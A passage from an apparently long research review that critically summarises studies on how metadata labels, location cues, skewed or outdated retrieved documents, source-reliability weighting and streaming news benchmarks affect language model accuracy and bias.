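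With both steps, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. The method also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. However, the researchers trained only one model for each setting, and all the text was in English.

To find out what the model was learning from the domains, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string. The score was still 56.7. A random string carries no information about a source except which documents came from it, and that seems to be enough. The most common 0.2% of domains supplied about 42% of the data. Replacing all the others with "unknown" lowered the score slightly, so the labels on rarer sources were useful too.

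Other researchers have found less consistent benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Training with full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when each test prompt included five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it included none. Labels for topic or quality did not speed up training. The researchers also could not reproduce MeCo's advantage, perhaps because their data, models and testing software differed.

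Prompt length may explain why the benefit depends on worked examples. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They generated strings of symbols from 32 combinations of grammar rules. For some models, half of the training strings carried labels identifying the rules used. At test time, every model received the start of a string without labels and had to complete it grammatically.

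| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels for three of the five rules | Labels for all five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

When a label identifies the rules, a model has less need to learn to infer them from a few symbols. A longer prompt gives it enough evidence to work them out. Real text has more clues than these strings, so the effect on an ordinary chatbot would probably be smaller. But people often ask short questions that leave out where they live, and a model trained with labels might do worse on these questions if the label is missing.

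### Choosing the right answer for a country

Unlike those experiments, *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether labels help a model answer differently for different places. The researchers trained models on English-language news, putting each article's web address, country and continent before its title and text. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on the same news without these labels, using the same 41.9 billion tokens.

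The test included 1,700 questions that don't name a country but have different answers in different countries. For example, the body that publishes census results is the Department of Census and Statistics in Sri Lanka and the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner in India. The researchers asked each question twice, once for each of two countries. A model passed if it scored the correct country's answer higher than the other country's both times.

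Without a location, the two prompts are identical, so no model can pass. The important comparison is between models trained with labels and models trained without them, when all of them receive the location with the question.

| Parameters | Location given with the question only | Location also given in training | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% | 1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% | 2.8 points |

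Mukherjee and colleagues also report larger gains in ordinary accuracy on these questions, of 6.7 points for the smaller model and 9.2 for the larger. They measured these gains by comparing models given the location both in training and with the question to models never given it. The gains therefore include the benefit of telling the model where the user is, which requires no new training.

Telling a model the location can work as well as training it with labels. Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary model of similar size, passed 25.3% of the pairs when given the location, about the same as the larger MAPLE model. The two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Other ordinary models did much worse, and one version of Google's Gemma 4 passed only 2.3%. Still, a developer with a suitable existing model may have little reason to retrain it with labels.

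The better MAPLE model chose the right answer from four options for both countries in only about 9% of pairs, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

The gain from training looks larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but each version had only one training run. The margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for chance differences between runs. The prompt also changed with model size, and the larger model's version told it to answer for the named country and "not a different country", which may explain some of its higher scores. Nobody has tested the method above 3 billion parameters, and a larger model might gain more from the labels or already do well without them.

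### Why the address carries most of the signal

Mukherjee and colleagues trained further models with only some of the labels to find out which mattered. The web address alone improved the prediction of news text nearly as much as all three labels together, while the country or continent alone improved it less.

About 43% of the web addresses in the training data contained a country code, usually in the ending, such as ".in" for India. Most of the others identify the newspaper. A model trained on many articles from one outlet can learn which country the outlet covers, along with its style and usual subjects. The MeCo result with random strings supports this explanation, because those strings preserved the source but hid the country code.

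Researchers disagree on how much of the address to include. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between using the full address and using only the domain, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the full address worked better. The part after the domain can name a topic or a section of the site, so it may matter more in some collections than in others.

However, the evidence for the address comes from predicting news articles, not from the paired questions. Knowing a newspaper's style makes its articles easier to predict but doesn't help with choosing the right census office. In the question test, the researchers used invented addresses such as www.globalfactcheck.org/lk, where only the last two letters indicated Sri Lanka, and also named the country in the prompt. The results therefore don't show that the address alone is enough to get local answers right.

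Labels cannot replace missing text either. When the researchers left one continent out of training, the models became worse at predicting its news, with or without labels. Importance weighting fails for the same reason when the training data does not overlap with the target data. The continents in the study were also incomplete. "Europe" consisted of the United Kingdom and Ireland, and "America" of the United States, Canada and Jamaica, so a model could learn little about Poland from the "Europe" label.

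A model can also come to depend on the labels. In a separate check with a different model design, a model that had labels in both training and testing reached a perplexity of 9.33 on held-out news. Without labels at test time, its perplexity rose to 10.45, worse than the 9.97 of a model that had never seen any. Gao and colleagues left labels out of the last 10% of training to prevent this problem, but MAPLE had no such stage.

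### Side effects of telling a model where the user is

Knowing a user's location can help a model answer some questions but distort its answers to others. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models requests unrelated to place, along with the user's country. They counted how often the answer mentioned that country or something closely tied to it, such as its capital. When a user in Kiribati asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B wrote "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

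Across 100 open-ended requests and 193 countries, Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the country in 0.04% of answers when given no location and in 31.7% when the location appeared in both the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a user profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country more often when the location was in the profile (16.0% of answers) than when it was in the system prompt (3.8%).

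The profile had some effect on Llama's answers even when it gave the location as "Unknown". The rate rose to between 0.5% and 2.9%, depending on the format, and some answers treated the word as a place name, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". Col and Chan describe this as an increase of 12 to 72 times, but from a baseline of only 8 answers in 19,300.

Some users would enjoy a story set in their own country, so not every local reference is a mistake. In their system prompt, Col and Chan told the models to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local details. But they searched mainly for exact place names, so they would have missed an answer that relied on a national stereotype without naming the country.

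The effect varied by region, with above-average rates for countries in Oceania in all five models and usually below-average rates for Asian countries. The researchers tried fine-tuning two of the models to ignore irrelevant locations, but Llama hardly changed and Qwen3-8B got worse. A service could instead supply the location only for questions whose answers depend on it, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them, including those, like the census question, that don't mention a place.

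### Borrowing from similar cities

Some cities have very few social media posts to label, so Ma and colleagues combined the posts with other evidence. They extended a method from *Bridging the Urban Divide* (Ma, Kamili and colleagues, 2026) and tested it on posts about the 2025 Californian wildfires and Hurricane Helene in Florida in 2024. The task was to label each post as negative, neutral or positive.

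The method has three steps:

1. Train one model on posts from every city, together with data on how people moved around each city that day. The movement data comes from devices that share their location, so it doesn't depend on anyone posting.
2. Use census figures and official disaster-risk scores to learn which cities are alike. This step covers more than 900 cities in each state, although only 29 in each had usable posts.
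3. Adapt the model to each city by training it further on that city's posts and on posts from the most similar cities.

In the last step, each local post has a weight of 1. A post borrowed from city j for use in city i has this weight:

α_ij = exp(γ s_ij) / Σ_k exp(γ s_ik)

Here s_ij is the similarity between cities i and j, γ controls how strongly the method favours the closest matches, and the sum covers all the cities from which city i borrows. The weights of the lending cities add up to 1, but each weight applies to every post from that city. Suppose a town has 10 posts and borrows from two equally similar cities with 100 posts each. Each borrowed post has a weight of 0.5, so the borrowed posts have a total weight of 100, while the town's own posts have a total weight of 10. The borrowed posts therefore make up about 91% of the evidence.

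Borrowing posts from other cities can change a city's apparent mood. In the data for Merced, California, it raised the share of positive posts from 0% to 34%, although nobody there had posted anything new. Ma and colleagues present such changes as better representation, but they would make the estimate more accurate only if people in Merced felt much like people in the cities the posts came from.

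Census figures and risk scores can also omit what matters most in a disaster. *Bridging the Urban Divide* mentions reports that people in western Altadena received evacuation orders several hours later than those further east. Because of such a delay, two places that match on income, housing and fire risk could have very different experiences. Borrowing more posts would not correct the resulting error, because the delay would be an omitted variable.

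The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three kinds of sentiment, with 100 as the maximum. Mistral is a general-purpose language model that the researchers used for comparison.

| Method | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 51.1 | 73.6 |
| Text only | 27.8 | 73.0 |
| Text and similar cities | 39.7 | 72.7 |
| Text and movement | 55.5 | 74.8 |
| Text, movement and similar cities | 59.2 | 76.2 |

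The full method did best in both disasters, but the jump in F1 from 27.8 for the text-only model to 59.2 in California exaggerates its benefit. The text-only model's accuracy was 71.4% and its average recall (the share of each kind of post that it found) was exactly one third. A program that labelled every post neutral would get the same accuracy, recall and F1. The gain over Mistral, a more useful comparison, was 8.1 points in California and 2.5 in Florida.

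Movement data accounted for most of the improvement over the text-only model. Without movement data, borrowing from similar cities slightly lowered the score in Florida. The full method did worse when the researchers described the movement data in words and added it to the text, scoring 41.8 in California and 68.9 in Florida.

The full method was worse than Mistral at recognising negative posts about the wildfires, with an F1 of 44.0 against 53.8. Adding similar cities to the model with movement data raised its F1 for positive posts from 33.3 to 46.8 but lowered it for negative posts from 47.9 to 44.0. An agency looking for people in distress might reasonably prefer Mistral, despite its lower average.

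The scores also combine all the cities, so readers can't tell whether the method became more accurate in places with few posts. A large gain in Los Angeles could outweigh a loss in Merced. There is some doubt about which movement data produced the Californian results, because the two papers name different suppliers but report identical scores.

Movement data is hard to interpret on its own. More positive posts tended to coincide with more travel in the Californian cities studied, but with less travel in three of the four Florida cities. Travel can mean evacuation, a return home or an ordinary trip to work, so a rule learned from the wildfires could be backwards for a hurricane. The model also used movement to estimate sentiment, so a correlation between the two isn't an independent check. Testing the estimates would require evidence from residents who didn't post, such as a survey or records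 of emergency calls.

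## Controlled tests of unbalanced documents given to a fixed model

Researchers can test how skewed documents in the context window affect a model's answers by asking the same question several times with different mixes of documents. If they change nothing else, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the mix. Experiments on web crawls rarely isolate causes so well, because one year's pages differ from another's in many ways.

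This control makes the tests less realistic. Researchers usually supply only a few short documents per question, and they often edit the documents or have a model write them. The tests can therefore show that a model has a weakness, but not how often real searches return such an unbalanced mix or how often a working service gives a wrong answer because of it. They also provide little evidence about how a model handles hundreds of long documents from sources it may recognise.

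### When one answer has more documents

Some questions have several right answers. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, the answer is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist of the same name. A web search will probably return many more pages about the player.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. One to three documents support each right answer, and the rest are irrelevant or contain a false answer that the researchers inserted.

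One test isolated the effect of the number of supporting documents by using 200 questions with two right answers each and removing the false and irrelevant documents. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had between one and three. Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, read all the documents in one prompt. A response counted as correct only if it gave both answers. As the better-supported answer gained documents, the score fell by up to 8%.

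Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the model favouring the answer that more documents support, although the score does not show which answer was missing. The extra documents also make the prompt longer, which could lower the score by itself. This seems less likely because a similar Llama model lost less than two points when given up to six irrelevant passages in another test, described below. The effect is modest, but the imbalance was only three to one. The model might omit the rarer answer much more often in a stream with 50 articles about one event and one about another.

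Wang and colleagues' remedy, MADAM-RAG, keeps the documents apart at first:

1. A separate copy of the model, called an agent, reads the question and one document, then gives an answer with an explanation.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the agents' answers and writes a combined answer. It can include several answers if they seem to concern different people or things.
3. Each agent receives the combined answer and may revise its own. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

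With MADAM-RAG, the score fell less as the imbalance grew. The table compares it with the usual method of putting all the documents in one prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of correct responses with one prompt, then with MADAM-RAG.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigDocs: several right answers | 54.2 → 58.2 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 51.5 → 63.0 |
| FaithEval: one right answer, with false documents | 27.3 → 43.1 | 38.5 → 57.7 | 21.0 → 38.5 |
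| RAMDocs: both problems, with uneven support | 32.6 → 34.4 | 20.6 → 26.4 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

The gains were smallest on RAMDocs, which combines the problems a real search is likely to produce. Llama improved by 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, which could be due to chance.

Giving every document its own agent protects an answer that only one document supports, whether that answer is true or false. In another test, one document supported each of two right answers, and the researchers added one to three documents with a false answer. The one-prompt method's score fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG did better, but it also got worse as the number of false documents grew. It also doesn't correct for copying, since three reprints of the same news report would get three agents.

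The method is also slow. *Architecture Matters* (2026) measured a median of 336.9 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 seconds for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. The method made 33 calls to the model per question, at a rough cost of 2.3 cents. The agents ran one after another in that test. Running them at the same time would remove most of the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of calls.

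### When the documents favour one side

A set of documents can be entirely true and still favour one side of an argument. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this with 210 questions on 42 disputed topics. They took a collection of about 52,000 documents and added two to seven per topic, all written by a language model and arguing for the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 model-written documents and concluded that the sources supported the claims in all 252.

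For each question, a search program passed the five highest-ranked documents to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. A score of +0.37 means there were 37 more supportive answers than opposed ones per 100 answers.

The score was +0.04 without the added documents. It rose to +0.115 when added supporting documents made up an average of 6.4% of the arguments on each topic, and to +0.373 when they made up 18.9%. Adding opposing documents instead lowered it to −0.129 and −0.325.

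The search step made the imbalance worse. At the highest level, the added documents made up 18.9% of the arguments in the collection, but they filled an average of 1.7 of the five places (35%) when they were supportive and 1.4 (28%) when they were opposed. A developer who checked only the collection would underestimate how one-sided the model's input was.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a warning to the prompt that the documents might be unbalanced, and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. The second changed which documents the model received. A small classifier labelled the 20 highest-ranked documents, and the system selected two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. If one kind was missing, the system searched further down the ranking, as far as the 50th document.

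| What the model received | Supporting documents added, 14.4% | Opposing documents added, 14.4% | Supporting documents added, 18.9% | Opposing documents added, 18.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.297 | −0.234 | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five and a warning | +0.167 | −0.215 | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents | +0.053 | +0.048 | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents and a warning | −0.005 | −0.034 | +0.024 | +0.019 |

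Most of the improvement came from balancing the documents. The warning alone helped somewhat when the added documents were supportive but made little difference when they were opposed. Even a warning that tells a model to consider both sides doesn't supply the arguments missing from the documents.

The combination also worked with four other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. At the highest level of added supporting documents, it lowered their scores from between +0.318 and +0.495 to between +0.045 and +0.063. Classifying 20 documents took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the time Claude took to write an answer.

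Choosing documents for variety was less reliable than balancing them. Yang and colleagues tried maximal marginal relevance, a standard method that avoids picking documents with similar content but can still pick documents that all argue for the same conclusion. When the added documents were opposed, this method let through slightly fewer of them than balancing did, but the score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing.

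The two-two-one rule assumes that both sides deserve equal space. That is reasonable for these questions, which the researchers chose because they have no widely accepted answer. But the same rule would make a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, look open by giving the model two documents on each side. The rule also can't balance the documents if the search finds none for one side, because the system then fills the empty places with whatever ranks highest.

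A score near zero can also hide problems, because it is an average over questions. Half of the answers could be strongly supportive and the other half strongly opposed.

The mix of documents seems to matter most when the question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, asked 16 models questions such as which of two people, a man and a woman, was the secretary. In some versions the text gave no clue, so the right answer was "unknown". They measured bias as the percentage of answers that followed a gender stereotype minus the percentage that went against one. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the difference was 2.1 points without documents and 9.7 points with ten documents from a collection of stereotyped sentences. The difference rose for all 16 models. When the text did say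 who the secretary was, the documents generally had much less influence.

### Balanced articles and unbalanced answers

Even when the documents are balanced, the model still chooses which of their facts to repeat. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* with 1,907 questions about US politics. Each question came with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning source. The researchers kept a question only if each article alone contained enough information to answer it.

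GPT-4o-mini first answered each question from one article at a time, and software split these reference answers into about 71,400 short facts. About 47,000 of these facts appeared in more than one side's answer. Of the facts that only one side gave, the researchers' software labelled about 5,200 as biased, meaning that including or stressing them could sway a reader, even if true. For example, a president's harsh campaign language may be accurately reported but tangential to the question.

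The tested models then answered from all three articles together. Lai and colleagues scored the answers on three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of all the shared and neutral facts that the answer includes.
- **BiasRatio** is the number of biased facts the answer repeats, divided by the number of facts in the answer.
- **SBias** is the share of one side's biased facts that the answer repeats, with a separate score for left, centre and right.

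Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, including two biased facts from the left and one from the right. Its BiasRatio is 3/20, or 15%. SBias accounts for how many biased facts each side offered. If the left offered four and the right offered one, SBias is 2/4, or 50%, for the left and 1/1, or 100%, for the right.

Models that included more information also tended to include more bias. GPT-4o-mini had the highest BiasRatio and the highest coverage, at 58.7%, although its coverage was probably helped by the fact that it wrote the reference answers. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest coverage, at 47.6%, and the lowest BiasRatio, at 7.6%.

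The table shows results for four of the eight models in a further test on 500 questions.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7% | 7.9% | 51.2% | 51.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9% | 12.0% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.0% | 10.0% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.0% | 10.0% | 50.8% | 65.1% | 63.5% |

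Qwen3 repeated biased facts from the right and centre considerably more often than those from the left, even though it received one article from each. Each SBias figure has a margin of error of five to six points, so this gap is probably not just chance. Qwen2 repeated those from all three sides at almost equal rates. Balanced input can therefore still produce unbalanced output, depending on the model.

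The evidence for a general lean is weaker. On the full set of questions, the four models other than GPT-4o-mini each repeated more of the right's biased facts than the centre's, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. None of these gaps was statistically significant, and the pattern did not hold for every model on the 500 questions. If the articles always came in the same order, a model that favoured a certain place in that order could also appear to favour a side.

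Newer and larger models were no better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a BiasRatio 2.5 points lower than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its SBias was higher for all three sides. The larger Llama 3.1 model also had higher SBias scores than the smaller one.

Lai and colleagues tried to reduce the bias with prompts and further training. Adding a short request for neutrality to Llama 2's prompt lowered its BiasRatio from 7.9% to 6.7% and its coverage from 44.7% to 43.7%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered BiasRatio to 2.6%. Most of that apparent improvement came from answers that included less, as coverage fell to 22.8%.

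SBias rose on all three sides after DPO, reaching 57% to 63%. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because answers that contain fewer facts, and a smaller share of biased ones, should repeat far fewer biased facts. Coverage and BiasRatio are therefore a safer guide to the effect of the training.

The labels are also uncertain, because people often disagree about whether a fact could sway readers. Five annotators reached only moderate agreement, and the labelling software did no better. The even supply of articles is artificial too. Commercial AI search may draw on a very uneven mix of outlets, which later audits of systems in use examine.

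### When a date changes the ranking

A recent date can be useful evidence when the answer to a question has changed, but it is a poor guide when an old document is just as relevant as a new one. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether false dates affect reranking, in which a language model reorders the results of an ordinary search.

Seven models each ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. The researchers then added a made-up publication date to every passage. The lowest-ranked passage got 1 January 2025, the one above it got 1 January 2024, and so on back to 1926 for the top passage. Each model then ranked the dated passages again.

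Every model moved passages with newer dates into the top ten. The average year of the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the largest shift, at 4.78 years. One passage moved 95 places. Larger models were generally less affected.

The dates influenced the ranking, but the shift of 4.78 years was small compared with what was possible. The top ten passages were initially dated 1926 to 1935, so replacing them all with the ten newest would have raised the average date by 90 years.

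The design also exaggerates the effect of dates. Because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, any passage that moved in from below had to be newer than the one it replaced. Even a little random reordering would have raised the average year of the top ten. Fang and colleagues don't report a second ranking without dates, which would have shown how much of the shift came from ordinary reshuffling.

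The researchers also ran a test with pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. A model chose the passage it judged more relevant, then chose again after the researchers dated its first choice 1980 and the other passage 2025. The table shows how often the choice changed, averaged over queries.

| Model | Choices reversed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.0% |
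| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% |

This is better evidence that dates matter, because it doesn't depend on positions in a long list. But any change to the text might flip some near-ties. The test didn't measure how often this happens, which it could have done by giving both passages the same date, so the percentages are best read as upper estimates of the date's effect.

The seven models, which include GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, are now old, and later work has not settled whether current models behave the same way. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about changing laws, still relies on Fang and colleagues for its account of how false dates affect rankings. It also describes evidence of a different kind of recency bias: models are much more accurate on modern court cases than on nineteenth-century ones.

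In scientific citation, by contrast, language models sometimes choose older work than humans do. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the papers that language models and human authors cite. When the purpose was to contrast a paper with other work, GPT-5.1 cited papers that were on average 2.8 years older than those humans cited, and DeepSeek-V3.2 cited papers that were 1.6 years older. Choosing citations is a different task from ranking dated passages, so these results don't contradict the earlier ones, but they make it risky to assume that every newer model prefers recent material.

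### When an outdated document sits beside the right one

Models can also give dates too little weight. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) made questions from facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia and gave models both the current and the outdated passage. The prompt included today's date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prioritise the most current information.

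For the results in the table, each model read three passages, one of which contained the right answer. Either the other two were both irrelevant, or one was irrelevant and the other outdated. The passages came in order of relevance to the question. The models could say they did not know, so the percentages of right and wrong answers don't add up to 100.

| Model | Right, without outdated passage | Right, with outdated passage | Wrong, without outdated passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
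|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

A single outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers for all three models, even though the right answer and both dates were in the prompt. An irrelevant passage did much less harm, probably because it contained no competing answer.

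This fits with Fang and colleagues' findings. The models they tested let dates affect rankings even when age should not have mattered, while the models in HoH often failed to use dates when the answer depended on them. Making a model favour newer documents more strongly would reduce the failures in HoH but probably worsen the bias that Fang and colleagues found.

The order of passages made a large difference, but no single order was best for every model. With the same kinds of passages, the larger Llama model was right 88.4% of the time when the newest came first and 73.5% when the oldest came first. Qwen did better with the oldest first (63.9%) than with the newest first (41.4%). A developer would need to retest the order after changing models.

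Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents out of the search results by ranking older ones lower. Outdated documents then reached the top five for 49.5% of questions, down from 88.4%. But the search also found documents with the right answer less often, 70.2% of the time, down from 87.1%. A fact that has not changed for years may appear only in an old document, which age alone cannot distinguish from an outdated one.

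The outdated passages in HoH were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia article, so they closely resembled the current ones. Outdated pages on the web come from many sources and may be easier or harder to recognise. HoH also gave each model only one outdated passage at a time in this test. In a live stream, old reports can greatly outnumber new ones. Benchmarks in which documents arrive over time reproduce this situation.

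### Weighting sources by estimated reliability

Neither counting documents nor checking their dates shows which sources are accurate. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, developed a method called RA-RAG that gives more influence to sources with a better record. It searches each source separately and has a model answer the question from that source alone, or reply "I don't know". The sources then vote:

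total for answer u = Σ vᵢ × 1(yᵢ = u)

Here yᵢ is the answer from source i and vᵢ is that source's weight. The term 1(yᵢ = u) equals 1 if the source gave answer u and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the answer with the highest total.

The method estimates the weights without human fact-checkers:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Put a set of test questions to all the sources and choose each answer by weighted vote.
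3. Set each source's reliability, wᵢ, to the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring "I don't know".
4. Calculate new weights as vᵢ = Nwᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

In one example, the question was when the eighth season of *Shameless* would return. Three of six sources had no answer. Two said November 2018, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and one said November 2017, with an estimated reliability of 0.89. A majority vote would choose 2018. Adding up the reliabilities gives 0.58 for 2018 and 0.89 for the correct answer, 2017. The rescaled weights widen the gap, with totals of 1.48 for 2018 and 4.34 for 2017.

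Most of the experiments used simulated sources, each with a set chance of containing true or false documents. RA-RAG did better than unweighted voting, especially when unreliable sources were in the majority. Querying every source takes a lot of computation, so the method can stop after finding the four most reliable ones with an answer. With 1,000 sources, stopping early cut the text the model processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

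Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. The estimate for the first politician was 0.175, close to the 0.165 that fact-checkers' verdicts implied. For the X account it was 0.660, below the true figure of 0.738. The researchers attribute the low estimate to recent posts having fewer other sources to confirm them. On a skewed stream, the same problem would affect places and subjects that few outlets cover.

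The method measures agreement between sources, which is a good guide to accuracy only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three of five outlets always copy the same news agency, which is right 60% of the time. The other two work independently, and each is right 90% of the time. The three copying outlets always outvote the other two, so the estimated reliability of those three is 100%. If an independent outlet never makes the same mistake as the agency, it agrees with the winning answer only when both are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time.

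The method would give each copy a new weight of 4 and each independent outlet 1.7, ranking the copies well above the better outlets. Repeating the process with these weights would preserve the error. Hwang and colleagues did not test sources that copy one another.

A source can also lose influence when it is right and the other sources are wrong. Suppose a local newspaper correctly reports how many homes a flood destroyed, while four national outlets repeat an early official estimate. The official figure would probably win the vote, and if the test questions included many such cases, the newspaper's weight would fall. The method could then worsen a geographic skew, because the people closest to an event are often the only ones with better information. Counting identical reports once would reduce the effect of copying, but protecting a lone accurate source requires evidence from outside the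 vote, such as official damage surveys or satellite images.

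## Benchmarks in which documents keep arriving

A streaming benchmark adds documents in date order and tests the model repeatedly as they accumulate, whereas the controlled tests gave a model one set of documents and asked for one answer. The right answer may change as documents arrive. If early reports of a flood put the number of deaths at three and later ones at twelve, a model that still answers "three" after the later reports is wrong. Repeated testing shows how long a model takes to update its answer and whether it later returns to the old one. The training experiments changed the models' weights, but the benchmarks below keep them fixed, so the models can get new information only from the documents they read.

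### A week of news at a time

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called StreamBench from six long-running news stories, three from 2016 and three from 2024–25. They include the Californian wildfires, martial law in South Korea and two US presidential elections. The stories contain 605 events and 15,354 articles. A model reads the articles through a moving seven-day window.

The benchmark tests two difficulties, and the Dixie Fire example includes both. Intra-topic conflict arises between older and newer reports on the same subject, such as when more articles give the outdated number of injured people than the current one. Inter-topic conflict comes from mixing subjects, such as when a model takes a figure from reports on the Bootleg Fire.

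Models had three tasks. In topic clustering, they took the articles one by one and assigned each to an existing topic or a new one. In question answering, they chose between four options using only articles published up to the date of the question. They also summarized each window. Lee and colleagues controlled how crowded the windows were by drawing at most one, three, five or ten articles per event.

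The table shows average scores out of 100. Small models have 1 to 4 billion parameters and large ones have 70 to 123 billion. Each cell gives the score with the articles alone, then the score when the researchers added structural cues, which are short records of the key facts about each event.

| Articles per event | Clustering, small models | Questions, small models | Questions, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
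| 1 | 86.0 → 85.8 | 72.1 → 81.8 | 87.4 → 94.9 |
| 3 | 70.0 → 72.4 | 76.0 → 82.1 | 92.1 → 95.3 |
| 5 | 68.0 → 71.8 | 77.2 → 82.5 | 91.7 → 95.5 |
| 10 | 68.0 → 72.3 | 75.4 → 81.9 | 91.4 → 95.0 |

Small models got much worse at clustering as the number of articles grew, while large models' scores fell only from 86.7 to 82.2. Some of the drop probably comes from the task itself, because with one article per event, many topics in a window have a single article, and a model that starts a new topic every time can score well. Gemma-2-2B scored above 90 with one article per event and between 49 and 61 with ten.

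Extra articles did not make question answering worse overall, and large models did better with up to ten articles per event than with one. Allowing ten means some events can have ten times as many articles as others, instead of every event having equal coverage. But the extra articles also gave the models more evidence for the right answer, so the result doesn't show that unequal coverage is harmless. In the controlled tests, the score fell when researchers added support for only one of two right answers.

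### Organizing facts by event

Each structural cue lists the people and places involved in an event, its result, and details such as its cause. GPT-4o extracted the cues from the article closest to a summary of the event, and people then checked them. Each event gets one cue, no matter how many articles cover it, so the cues partly offset unequal coverage.

The cues raised scores by up to 4.37 points in clustering and 9.63 points in question answering, both for small models. In summarization, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, rose by less than one point. A language model acting as judge rated summaries written with cues higher on coverage of important facts but not on coherence.

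Lee and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in question answering to the way the cues organize information. Their own comparison gives organization a smaller share:

| What the model received | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| All the articles | 80.3% | 89.7% |
| Only articles similar to the question | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| All the articles and a plain list of facts | 85.3% | 92.4% |
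| All the articles and the same facts grouped by event | 88.3% | 95.3% |

Grouping the facts added 3.0 of Gemma's 8.0 points and 2.9 of Qwen's 5.6. The rest came from having the facts in a short list.

Even that list gave the models help that a live system would lack. The researchers took the correct answers from the fields of the cues, so adding the cues meant that each answer also appeared in a much shorter text. They also wrote the cues afterwards, with complete information about every event. A live system would have to write its records while reports were still arriving and work out which reports described the same event.

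Cues helped most with questions that require finding and combining facts. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on counting questions and by 7.8 points on questions about the order of events. Even with cues, 21% of answers to questions about who or what is current were wrong. Asked for the current Israeli deputy defence minister, for example, a model chose Avi Dichter, who appeared in an earlier event, over Eli Ben-Dahan, although the cues included both names. On questions about the most recent development, the cues lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, perhaps because they gave the model more candidates.

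Lee and colleagues conclude that models of every size have trouble with questions about current states. But the largest model, Mistral-Large, got only 4.3% of those questions wrong, so the problem may mostly affect small models. All the models in the study have knowledge cutoffs in 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may do better still.

### The same question after every passage

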